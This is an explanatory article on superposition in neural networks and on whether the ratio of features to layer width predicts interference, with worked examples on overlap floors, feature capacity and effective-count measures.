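# Does the ratio of features to layer capacity predict interference in neural networks?

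## Features, shared dimensions and interference

Each layer of an artificial neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The length of the list is the layer's width, m, so the activations for one input form a vector in m-dimensional space. Researchers who study what a trained network computes usually describe this vector in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French" or "contains a dog". The designer chooses the width, but text or images may have far more than m properties worth representing. Features then share dimensions and can disturb one another, which researchers call interference. A natural guess is that interference increases with crowding, and so can be predicted from the ratio of the features a layer must represent to its capacity for them.

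Most work on this question starts from the description of activations in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the activation space, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and is zero when the feature is absent. The sum is linear in the feature strengths, but each strength can be a complicated function of the input. The claim that real networks work this way, at least approximately, is called the linear representation hypothesis.

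The simplest way to read feature i out of the layer is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. If every direction has length one, the result is fᵢ plus an unwanted term ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ for each other active feature j. If every pair of directions is also orthogonal, these terms are zero and the result is exactly fᵢ.

An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually orthogonal directions. If a weighted sum of nonzero orthogonal vectors is zero, its inner product with any one of them leaves only that vector's own term, so that vector's weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and m dimensions hold at most m independent vectors. A network that represents more than m features in this space must therefore let some of their directions overlap. Representing more features than dimensions along overlapping directions is called superposition. It can be worthwhile because features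 tend to be sparse, with only a small number k active on any one input, and a feature interferes with others only when it is active.

### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the smallest case, in which two independent features share a layer with a single dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first has the direction +1 and the second has the direction −1, so the layer's value is h = f₁ − f₂. The overlap, which is the inner product of the two directions, is −1, the largest possible magnitude for two unit vectors. A ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then reads out the features. ReLU(h) estimates the first feature and ReLU(−h) estimates the second.

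| Active features | Probability | h | Estimates | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are active. In that case h is zero, just as it is when neither is active, so no readout could distinguish the two cases, and this one reports both features as absent. The expected total error is 2p². If the whole dimension instead represents the first feature and the second is always reported as absent, the error is 1 whenever the second is active, or p on average. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a fifty-fold difference.

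The comparison slightly favors sharing. Shi and colleagues point out that a readout with no information about the dropped feature should output the feature's average, p, instead of zero. That lowers the error of dropping it to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point against the same ReLU readout from 1/2 to 1/3. This correction makes almost no difference for rare features.

How well a feature can be recovered depends heavily on the readout. A standard score is R², the share of a feature's variance that the estimate explains, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The ReLU readout scores 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features get rarer. The best linear readout scores exactly 1/2 at every p, because h has twice the variance of f₁, half of it from the other feature, and rescaling h cannot separate the halves. A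 linear probe, which is a linear model that predicts a property from activations, will therefore score at most 1/2 on the first feature, even when the features are rare enough for one ReLU to recover it almost perfectly.

In every case, two features shared one dimension, so the ratio was 2. The unexplained variance still ranged from almost nothing to half, depending on how often the features were active and on the readout. A claim that the ratio predicts interference is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the readout.

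Rarity helps the ReLU readout but not the linear one, and a distinction from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why. Alternating interference occurs when one feature is active and the other is not, and the readout has to avoid reporting the absent one. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and the readout has to report both at the right strength. For two independent features, each active with probability p, the alternating case has probability 2p(1 − p), which is roughly proportional to p when p is small, and the simultaneous case has probability p². In the example, the ReLU removes all the alternating interference but leaves the simultaneous kind, while a linear readout can't remove either.

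The benefit of representing a feature also grows in proportion to p. As features get rarer, the harm from alternating interference therefore shrinks at the same rate as the benefit, while the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks faster. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that whether a network uses superposition depends mostly on simultaneous interference. Features that never occur together can share dimensions without any simultaneous interference, however often each occurs. For example, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same word.

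### Overlap, cross-talk and damage

Authors use the word "interference" for at least three quantities. Some mean overlap, the geometric relation between two features' directions. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for instance, two features interfere when the inner product of their directions is not zero, and positive inner products are the harmful ones. Overlap is a property of the network's weights and exists whether or not any input activates the two features.

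Other authors use "interference" to mean cross-talk, the unwanted terms that overlap adds to a readout on an actual input. Cross-talk requires both overlap and other active features. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) approximate its variance as the product of the number of active features that the network represents, the mean square of an active feature's strength, and the mean squared overlap. Halving the number of these active features therefore halves the variance, even if no feature's direction changes.

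"Interference" can also mean damage to what the network does. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) treats interference as a cause of lost task performance. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) is about a related harm, in which a training update that strengthens one feature disturbs another with an overlapping direction, and the network may forget something it had learned.

Overlap, cross-talk and final error often rise together, but one can be large while another is zero. In the one-dimensional example, the overlap is at its maximum. When only the second feature is active, the cross-talk in the readout of the first is −1, as large in magnitude as a real signal. The ReLU then sets this value to zero, so there is no final error.

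Overlap can even help a network reconstruct its input. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of words that occur near one another in Wikipedia text. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the estimate for "Christmas". Because the two words tend to occur together, this increase is often in the right direction. Measuring overlap alone is therefore not enough to tell how much harm it does, or whether it does any.

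### Polysemantic neurons

Much of the interest in superposition comes from the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron here is a single coordinate of a layer that applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately. Neel Nanda (2023), in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of dice and on pictures of poets. Superposition would explain such neurons, because if a layer's neurons respond to more features than there are neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. However, polysemantic neurons alone don't show that a layer has more features than neurons.

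A layer can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, even when it has a dimension for every feature and no interference. In a layer with two neurons and two features, assigning one feature to each neuron gives h = (f₁, f₂). Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees turns them into (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and the neurons then carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the inner product of h with the first direction still returns f₁ exactly.

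Neurons can respond to several features for reasons other than rotation or superposition. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learned to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural way to do this is to compute x + y and x − y, because the difference of their squares is 4xy. Neurons that compute these respond to both inputs, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has four.

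Polysemanticity scores can also be misleading. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to words with more than one sense. Among the flagged neurons, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form, although the score would suggest two different concepts.

Polysemanticity is visible in a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues stress that showing superposition conclusively requires counting features and finding more of them than neurons. Nobody has yet settled whether superposition occurs in large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis.

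### Pressure and packing

Even if features could be counted perfectly, the ratio would depend on which features were counted. Let d be the number of features present in the data and worth representing, and r the number that the network actually represents. The ratio d/m is the pressure on the layer, and r/m is the packing, which training determines. The research note on polysemanticity gives an example in which the world contains 10 million features but a network of width 10,000 represents only 10 of them. The pressure is 1,000 features per dimension, the packing is one feature per thousand dimensions, and the layer does not need superposition. If the same layer represented a million of those features, the pressure would be the same but the packing would be 100 features per dimension.

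Small trained networks show the same gap. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and observed that the number of features hardly matters once it far exceeds the width. Doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned. In that regime, doubling m halves the pressure but does not change the packing.

Guo and colleagues found that pressure and packing can move in opposite directions. They trained networks of increasing width on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active per input, and estimated r with a participation ratio (an effective count of the directions that are not close to zero). Pressure fell throughout as width grew, while packing stayed above 1 and peaked around the width at which the networks first represented every feature. Past that width, r equals d and the two ratios are equal.

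The value of r also depends on what counts as representing a feature. Shi and colleagues propose counting only overlapping features that one readout can recover to a stated accuracy. By that rule, if the required accuracy is above R² = 1/2, the one-dimensional example has a packing of 2 for a ReLU readout of rare features and 0 for a linear readout.

In a synthetic experiment, the researcher writes the features and knows d. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers treat those directions as estimates of the features. They choose the dictionary's size before training, so it is not a count of the features in the original network. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary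 of 34 million directions for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million were ever active, and even those 12 million may include several versions of one feature. Studies of real networks, such as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), have to extract features this way first, so errors in the extraction also affect the numerators of their ratios.

### What a fair test needs

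The hypothesis is that more features per unit of capacity means more interference, other things being equal. Testing it requires counting the features independently of the interference. If a researcher infers how crowded a layer is from how much its directions overlap, the finding that crowded layers have more overlap is circular. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the features are known. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses such data, keeps the number of features fixed and reduces the number of dimensions. Overlap increases as a result. It is measured by taking each feature's largest cosine similarity to any other and averaging over features. This clearly supports the hypothesis for overlap, but cross-talk and damage need separate measurements, such as readout error or task performance.

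The effect of the ratio is hard to isolate because how often features are active, how they correlate, what readout the network uses and how long it trains can all change the outcome at a fixed ratio. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a sweep that included networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where every feature could have its own dimension and the correct result was no superposition. In the first run, about 8% of features were classed as superposed when each feature was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%. The cause was too little training, which at high sparsity can look like superposition even when a layer has enough dimensions for every feature.

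## Ways to measure how crowded a layer is

The simplest measure of crowding is the pressure, d/m, which is the number of features divided by the layer's width. Researchers can compute it only for synthetic data, where they know the features. It does not depend on the weights, so training does not change it. Shi and colleagues include d/m among seven quantities that come up in discussions of capacity, and point out that it counts candidate directions, not the features a readout could recover. Other measures replace d with an estimate of how many features the network represents, or m with an estimate of how much of the width it uses.

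### Measures computed from the weights

If the features are known, their directions form the columns of a matrix W with m rows and d columns. In small trained networks, a represented feature often has a direction of length close to one, and an unrepresented feature has a direction of length close to zero. Adding up the squared lengths then roughly counts the represented features. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of W, and dividing it by the width gives an estimate of the packing:

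‖W‖² / m = (|w₁|² + |w₂|² + … + |w_d|²) / m

Elhage and colleagues used the number of dimensions per feature, the inverse of the ratio of features to dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses the ratio as its measure of superposition. It also separately counts represented features, including every feature whose direction is at least 0.01 long. A direction of exactly that length adds 1 to the count but only 0.0001 to the squared norm, so the two numbers can differ when many directions are short.

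The main weakness of the Frobenius ratio is that it depends on the lengths of the feature vectors. Doubling every weight quadruples the ratio but leaves the angles between the vectors unchanged. Prieto and colleagues explain that a network needs lengths near one when it recovers each feature separately and relies on a ReLU to remove cross-talk. Correlated features allow a different solution. If d features are so correlated that they vary along only m directions, principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, recovers all d of them exactly with a linear readout. The rows of its W are orthogonal and have length one, so the squared norm is m and the ratio is 1, however large d is.

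Feature capacity avoids the problem of overall scale. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it for feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The capacity is 1 if the direction is orthogonal to all the others and falls as overlaps grow. An unrepresented feature has capacity 0 by convention. Two opposite directions in one dimension have a capacity of 1/2 each, three directions spaced evenly in a plane have 2/3 each, and five have 2/5 each.

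Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "feature dimensionality", a name that often causes confusion. Their formula looks different, but Shi and colleagues show that multiplying its numerator and denominator by |wᵢ|² gives Cᵢ. In work that follows the 2022 paper, the term therefore means the fraction of a dimension that one feature has to itself, not the number of features or the number of dimensions that a set of activations occupies.

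The capacities of all the features add up to at most m. A shortened version of the proof by Scherlis and colleagues starts from the d × d matrix G of all the inner products wᵢ · wⱼ, which has rank at most m. Let gᵢ be its i-th column, eᵢ the i-th coordinate vector, and P the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of G span. Then:

1. The capacity Cᵢ equals (gᵢ · eᵢ)² / |gᵢ|².
2. Since gᵢ already lies in the column space, gᵢ · eᵢ = gᵢ · Peᵢ.
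3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Cᵢ ≤ |Peᵢ|², which is the i-th diagonal entry of P.
4. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which is at most m.

Total capacity therefore measures how fully and evenly the network uses its dimensions, and can't be used to count features beyond the width. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* reports the total for networks with eight neurons and treats a higher value as a sign of less superposition. But in its ordinary dense networks, the total rose from 1.9 with 12 inputs to 7.7 with 128, even though more inputs were sharing the same eight neurons. A higher total is a sign of less superposition only when comparing networks with the same number of features. Dividing the total by d gives the average capacity, which is at most m/d.

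Capacity is directly related to cross-talk. Scherlis and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between feature i and its readout wᵢ · h. For two opposite features in one dimension, this is 1/2, which is the best any linear readout can do in that example. In general, a different linear readout may do better than wᵢ · h. The paper also defines an alternative capacity, which first rescales the activation space so that the directions are spread evenly. Scherlis and colleagues suggest, without checking, that this version corresponds to the best linear readout. They are correct, because the alternative capacity and the best linear readout's squared correlation both equal wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ when the rows of W are linearly independent. The alternative capacities always add up to m.

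It follows that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readouts have an average R² of exactly m/d, as long as the network uses all its dimensions. Their average error therefore depends only on the ratio d/m. The arrangement of the directions affects only how the total R² is divided among features, and sparsity has no effect. For nonlinear readouts, d/m does not determine the average error, because sparsity also matters. The two opposite features each have a capacity of 1/2 whether they are common or rare, but a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly when they are rare.

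The packing degree formalizes Shi and colleagues' rule that only recoverable features count. To compute it, one chooses a class of decoders and a tolerance ε, finds the largest set of overlapping features that a single decoder from the class can recover with R² of at least 1 − ε, and divides its size by m. This calculation requires the weights and the distribution of the features. In the one-dimensional example with a ReLU readout, the packing degree is 2 as long as p is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.048 for a required R² of 0.95. If the features are more frequent, it drops to 0 even though the weights haven't changed.

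The packing degree differs from r/m because it includes a feature only if that feature overlaps another in the set. A layer with m orthogonal and perfectly readable features therefore has a packing degree of 0. The definition already includes recovery error, so a finding that the packing degree predicts recovery error would be partly circular.

### Effective counts

Features differ in how strongly or how often a network uses them, so many measures replace a plain count with an effective count. The starting point is a list of nonnegative values, such as squared lengths or total activations. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1. Two common effective counts are

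exp(H) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)  and  participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. In terms of the original values, the participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. If n values are equal and the rest are zero, both counts are exactly n. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* notes, both belong to a family called the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the effective number of species in an ecosystem.

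The two counts differ when the shares are unequal. For shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy H is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 4 ≈ 1.04, so exp(H) is about 2.83. The squared shares add up to 0.375, so the participation ratio is 1/0.375 ≈ 2.67. The gap is small here, but it can be large when there are many small shares.

| Shares | Nonzero values | exp(H) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
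| 0.5 and a hundred shares of 0.005 | 101 | 20 | 3.96 |

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both kinds of count to study how varied language models' outputs are, and likewise notes that the entropy version is more sensitive to a long tail. Researchers expect features in language models to have such a tail, with a few common features and many rare ones. In the second row of the table, switching from one count to the other changes the estimate fivefold, so ratios from different studies are comparable only if they use the same effective count.

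### Two uses of the participation ratio

The participation ratio appears in this literature in two roles that are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues apply it to the squared lengths of known feature directions:

r = (Σ |wᵢ|²)² / Σ |wᵢ|⁴

The quantity r estimates how many features the network represents. It ranges from 1 to d, so it can exceed m, and r/m measures how densely the features are packed. Unlike the Frobenius norm, r does not change when all the weights double. It also needs no threshold for deciding which features to count. Computing r requires the feature directions, but the result depends only on their lengths. If all d directions had the same length and pointed the same way, r would still be d, although no readout could separate the features.

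Other researchers apply the participation ratio to the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. These eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ are the variances of the activations along m perpendicular axes, and the formula becomes (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ². This version requires only a sample of activations. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of the rank, because shrinking one of n equal eigenvalues moves the result from n to somewhere between n − 1 and n. A layer of width m has m eigenvalues, so the result cannot exceed m.

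The participation ratio of the covariance of h can't count features in superposition. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ². The covariance of h is then σ²WWᵀ. If the directions have length one and are spread evenly, WWᵀ is d/m times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue equals σ²d/m. The eigenvalues sum to σ²d and their squares sum to σ⁴d²/m, which gives a participation ratio of m. Adding more evenly spread features raises all the eigenvalues equally, so the ratio stays at m. For five evenly spaced features in a plane, the participation ratio of the lengths is 5 and that of the covariance is 2. For 1,000 evenly spread features in ten dimensions, the ratio is 1,000 for the lengths and 10 for the covariance.

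*Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes abandoning an early attempt to use eigenvalues because a covariance matrix has rank at most m. That limit holds for the layer's own activations, but the paper also applies it to the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, whose ReLU can raise the rank above m. In the one-dimensional example, the outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) have a covariance matrix of rank 2, although the layer has width 1.

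The covariance version can still be useful as a denominator, as an estimate of how many dimensions the network actually uses. In one case, dividing by it gives an exact result. For uncorrelated features with equal variance and directions of length one, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ add up to d, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared inner products (wᵢ · wⱼ)². Rearranging gives

average squared overlap = (d/PR − 1) / (d − 1)

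where PR is the participation ratio of the covariance and the average is over pairs of different features. With d fixed, a larger ratio of features to effective dimensions always means more overlap on average. Since this is an algebraic identity, an experiment that found such a relationship for features of this kind would only confirm the algebra. Whether the ratio also predicts cross-talk in a nonlinear readout, or damage to behavior, is an empirical question.

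The identity fails when features have unequal variances. Take a layer with 100 dimensions and 100 orthogonal features, one with 100 times the variance of each of the others. The participation ratio of the covariance is about 3.9, so the layer appears to have more than 25 features per effective dimension, even though none of them overlap. If a researcher doesn't subtract the mean activation, a large mean can also dominate the participation ratio. With Q samples, the centered covariance has at most Q − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so a small sample limits the estimate however many dimensions the network uses.

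### Effective features from a sparse autoencoder

For a trained network whose features are unknown, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates a count from the outputs of a sparse autoencoder. The method has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the layer's activations, with a penalty on the total size of its outputs so that only a few are active at once.
2. For each learned direction i, add up the size of its output over many inputs, and divide by the total for all directions. This gives its share pᵢ.
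3. Compute the number of effective features, F = exp(H).
4. Divide by the width to get ψ = F/m.

The paper treats ψ = 1 as the limit of representation without interference, and takes ψ = 2 to mean that a layer simulates twice as many neurons as it has. Directions that are rarely or weakly active add little to F, so F can be far below the number of active directions. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, F was 5,600 for 21,000 active directions.

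The paper's main validation used 100 small networks, each trained to compress 20 features into five neurons. The networks differed in how sparse their inputs were, with inputs ranging from almost always active to almost never active. Because the true directions were available, the researchers could compute a reference value of superposition from each network's weights. They then trained autoencoders with 40 directions on the activations alone. The resulting ψ correlated with the reference values at 0.94. The squared Frobenius norm of the autoencoder's weights did much worse, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the researchers expected 1 to 4.

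This is good evidence that ψ can recover differences in packing without access to the true features. The test provides no evidence about pressure, because d/m was 4 in all 100 networks and only the packing varied. A high correlation also does not mean the absolute values are right. The reference values came from the weights, so the test did not show whether ψ predicts cross-talk or recovery error.

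The value of ψ also depends on the autoencoder's size and penalty. The researchers trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to compute the parity of small groups of bits, and varied the autoencoder's size from half to 16 times the layer's width. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F leveled off as the autoencoder grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing at every size they tried, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting single features into several directions. With a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features altogether. F also can't exceed the number of directions in the autoencoder, so an autoencoder half as wide as the layer can't produce a ψ above 0.5. The researchers recommend comparing networks only when the autoencoder settings are identical, and treating the results as relative rather than as literal counts.

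The paper makes the stronger claim that using fewer than F neurons guarantees interference and that F neurons are enough to avoid it. The first part is true if interference means overlap. F can't exceed the number of directions with a nonzero share, so if F is greater than the number of neurons, m, then more than m directions are in use and they can't all be orthogonal.

If interference means an error in the final readout, F can exceed m without interference. For example, two opposite features in one dimension, equally strong and equally common, have shares of 0.5 each, so F is 2, while m is 1. If the features never occur together, a ReLU recovers both without error. If they are independent and rare, the recovery is still almost perfect. F is the same in both cases because the shares do not depend on which features are active together.

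The second part of the claim is wrong because F neurons are not always enough even to prevent overlap. Three features with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an F of about 1.5, but three directions cannot all be orthogonal in a layer with two neurons. The paper bases its interpretation on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns the average length of a code for symbols that arrive one at a time. The theorem does not determine how many neurons a layer needs, because a layer can carry several features at once and its neurons take continuous values. F is better understood as an effective count of directions in use than as a minimum width.

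### Features per effective dimension

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) estimates both the number of features and the capacity of a layer in networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The paper starts with a list of labelled concepts and finds a direction for each, either from a linear probe or from the average activation of the graphs in a class. It keeps only the concepts that the network has evidently learned. For probes, this means an AUC of at least 0.60, where AUC measures how well the probe separates positive from negative cases and 0.5 is chance.

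With n such features, they form a matrix of the n directions and compute its singular values, which measure how far the directions extend along perpendicular axes. The effective rank is exp(H) for these singular values after dividing them by their sum. The Superposition Index is

SI = n / effective rank

An index of 1 means the directions are spread over as many effective dimensions as there are features. Higher values mean features share dimensions, though the layer may still have unused ones. For example, two nearly parallel directions have an index close to 2 even in a layer with 1,000 neurons. The method also counts only concepts that the researchers labeled. That works for small artificial tasks, but in a language model it would leave out most of the features.

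Pertl and colleagues supplement the index with a second measure, Welch-normalised overlap, because the index does not describe angles. Let c be the average squared cosine between pairs of different features, and e the effective rank rounded up to a whole number. Random directions in e dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/e. The lowest possible average, which comes from a bound by Welch, is b = (n − e) / (e(n − 1)) if n is at least e, and 0 otherwise. The measure is

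WNO = (c − b) / (1/e − b)

This measure is 0 for the best possible arrangement, 1 for random directions and above 1 for arrangements worse than random. It can make small differences look large. For 1,000 features in 100 effective dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.0100 for random directions and 0.0090 for the best arrangement, so going from 1 to 0 on this scale lowers the average squared cosine by only a tenth.

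The paper argues that the index needs a supplement by comparing six directions that form a regular hexagon in a plane with six directions in two opposite clusters. It gives both an effective rank of about 2, but tight clusters in exactly opposite directions would lie along one line and have an effective rank of about 1. Two clusters at right angles, each with three identical directions, do have an effective rank of 2 and an index of 3, the same as the hexagon. However, Welch-normalised overlap cannot distinguish these two arrangements either, because both have an average squared cosine of 0.4, the minimum for six directions in a plane, and therefore score 0.

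Almost every other measure also gives the same result for the two arrangements. For both, d/m is 3, the squared Frobenius norm divided by m is 3, the participation ratio of the lengths is 6, and each feature has a capacity of 1/3. But if exactly one feature is active at a time, with strength 1, a decoder can always identify it only in the hexagon. There, the decoder can take the inner product of h with each direction, double it, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. This returns 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other five. In the clusters, the three features in each cluster produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell them apart.

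The packing degree does separate the two cases. With a strict tolerance and this kind of decoder, it is 3 for the hexagon and 0 for the clusters. An ideal sparse autoencoder would also separate them, but it would make the clusters look uncrowded even though their features are impossible to tell apart. It would find six directions in the hexagon, for a ψ of 3, and only two in the clusters, for a ψ of 1.

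### Measuring the interference itself

Testing any of these ratios also requires a measure of the interference it is supposed to predict. The most common measure is the overlap between feature directions, but it ignores how often and how strongly features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes "effective interference", which multiplies three quantities for each pair of features: the overlap of their directions, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths when both are active. Features that are never active together contribute nothing, even if their directions overlap heavily. A frequent weak interaction can have the same value as a rare strong one, so the paper also reports the three quantities separately.

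For the two opposite features in one dimension, each independently active with probability p, the overlap is −1 and the effective interference is −p², or −0.0001 at p = 0.01. The sign shows whether the two contributions reinforce or cancel each other in the reconstructed activation. Costa and Tolooshams caution that the sign alone does not show whether the interaction helps or harms reconstruction or behavior. The measure is zero on every input where only one of the two features is active, so it leaves out alternating interference, which accounts for most of the error of a linear readout when features are rare.

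### Dividing by routed capacity

In a mixture-of-experts network, a layer consists of many sub-networks, called experts. A router runs only a few of them on each input, so the width available to one input is smaller than the layer's total width. To account for this, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) computes feature capacity and features per dimension separately within each expert. Gülmez (2026), in *DynaMoE*, instead proposes a single ratio for each layer, the "Superposition Pressure Proxy". It divides a feature dimensionality, estimated with a participation ratio, by the effective capacity that results from the width of the experts the router selects.

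Gülmez proposed this ratio for future work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but did not compute it. No published study appears to have divided a participation ratio by routed capacity and checked the result against measured interference.

The definition also doesn't specify which participation ratio to use. Computing it from the lengths of feature directions would require knowing the features first. If it is computed from the covariance of activations, the numerator can't exceed the width of the activations, and it doesn't increase when a layer represents more features, if they are evenly spread. The ratio would then compare the number of dimensions the activations occupy with the width of the selected experts, and could miss superposition entirely.

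The choice of inputs also affects the result. Suppose a layer has ten experts of 20 neurons each, and the router runs one expert per input. Suppose also that the inputs to each expert vary equally along ten dimensions, orthogonal to those of the other experts. Over all inputs, the participation ratio of the covariance is 100, and dividing it by the routed width of 20 gives 5, which suggests severe crowding. Over the inputs to any one expert, the participation ratio is 10, and dividing it by 20 gives 0.5. A useful version would have to compute the numerator and denominator over the same group of inputs.

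## What mathematics says width can hold

If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. The number of features and the layer's width determine the smallest possible average overlap. This minimum is the most direct link between the ratio and interference, but it depends only weakly on the ratio once the ratio is large.

### The floor on overlap

Take d unit-length feature directions in m dimensions, with d greater than m. Let G be the d × d matrix of their inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and the rest are the overlaps.

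1. The eigenvalues of G add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is d.
2. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in an m-dimensional space.
3. If m numbers add up to d, their squares add up to at least d²/m, with equality when the numbers are all the same.
4. The squared eigenvalues also add up to the sum of all the squared entries of G. The diagonal contributes d to this sum, so the squared overlaps add up to at least d²/m − d, or d(d − m)/m.

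Each of the d features has d − 1 partners. Dividing by d(d − 1) gives the floor:

mean squared overlap ≥ (d − m) / (m(d − 1))

This is the Welch bound, which marks zero on the scale of Welch-normalised overlap. Five directions forming a regular pentagon in a plane provide a check. Each has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two at 144 degrees, with squared overlaps of about 0.095 and 0.655 respectively. The four squared overlaps add up to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is 7.5. The formula gives the same total, 5 × 3/2, and the mean over the 20 ordered pairs is 7.5/20 = 0.375.

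The pentagon reaches the floor because it is a tight frame, meaning a set of vectors that uses all of its dimensions equally. Some overlaps can still be large when the average reaches the floor. The largest overlap in any arrangement is at least the square root of the floor, and it equals that value only if the arrangement is a tight frame in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. Three directions at 120 degrees achieve this, with overlaps of magnitude 1/2. The pentagon's largest overlap has magnitude 0.81, while the square root of its floor is 0.61.

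### Where the ratio matters

When d is large, the floor is close to (1/m)(1 − m/d). The ratio appears only in the second factor, which rises from 0 at d = m towards 1 as d grows.

| Width m | Features d | Ratio d/m | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 1.1 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.0009 |

At width 100, raising the ratio from 1.1 to 2 multiplies the floor on overlap by more than five, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds only about 11%. Width has a much larger effect at these high ratios. At a fixed ratio of 10, widening the layer from 100 to 1,000 dimensions cuts the floor tenfold, to about the level of a 100-dimensional layer with a ratio of 1.1. The ratio is therefore a good guide to the least possible overlap when it is close to 1, but not when comparing layers with high ratios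 and different widths.

Cross-talk also depends on how many features are active. When k features of strength one are active in the best arrangement, the variance of the cross-talk is k times the floor, according to the approximation from Guo and colleagues. With 20 active features and a ratio of 10, the variance is about 0.18 at width 100 and 0.018 at width 1,000.

The ratio predicts cross-talk across widths if k grows in proportion to d. Suppose each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, so k averages pd. The variance is then about p(d/m − 1), which for a given p depends only on the ratio d/m. At p = 0.02 and a ratio of 10, k averages 20 at width 100 and 200 at width 1,000, and the variance is about 0.18 at both. But if the extra features in a wider layer are mostly rare ones, k grows more slowly than d, and the wider layer has less cross-talk at the same ratio.

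When d is much larger than m, the variance is close to k/m, so it depends on the width divided by the number of items superposed. This result is familiar from vector-symbolic architectures, older memory models that assign each item a random vector and store several items as the sum of their vectors. To test whether an item is in the memory, one takes the inner product of its vector with the sum. The result is about 1 if the item is there and about 0 if it is not, plus noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/m). *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists these models among the precursors of its own analysis.

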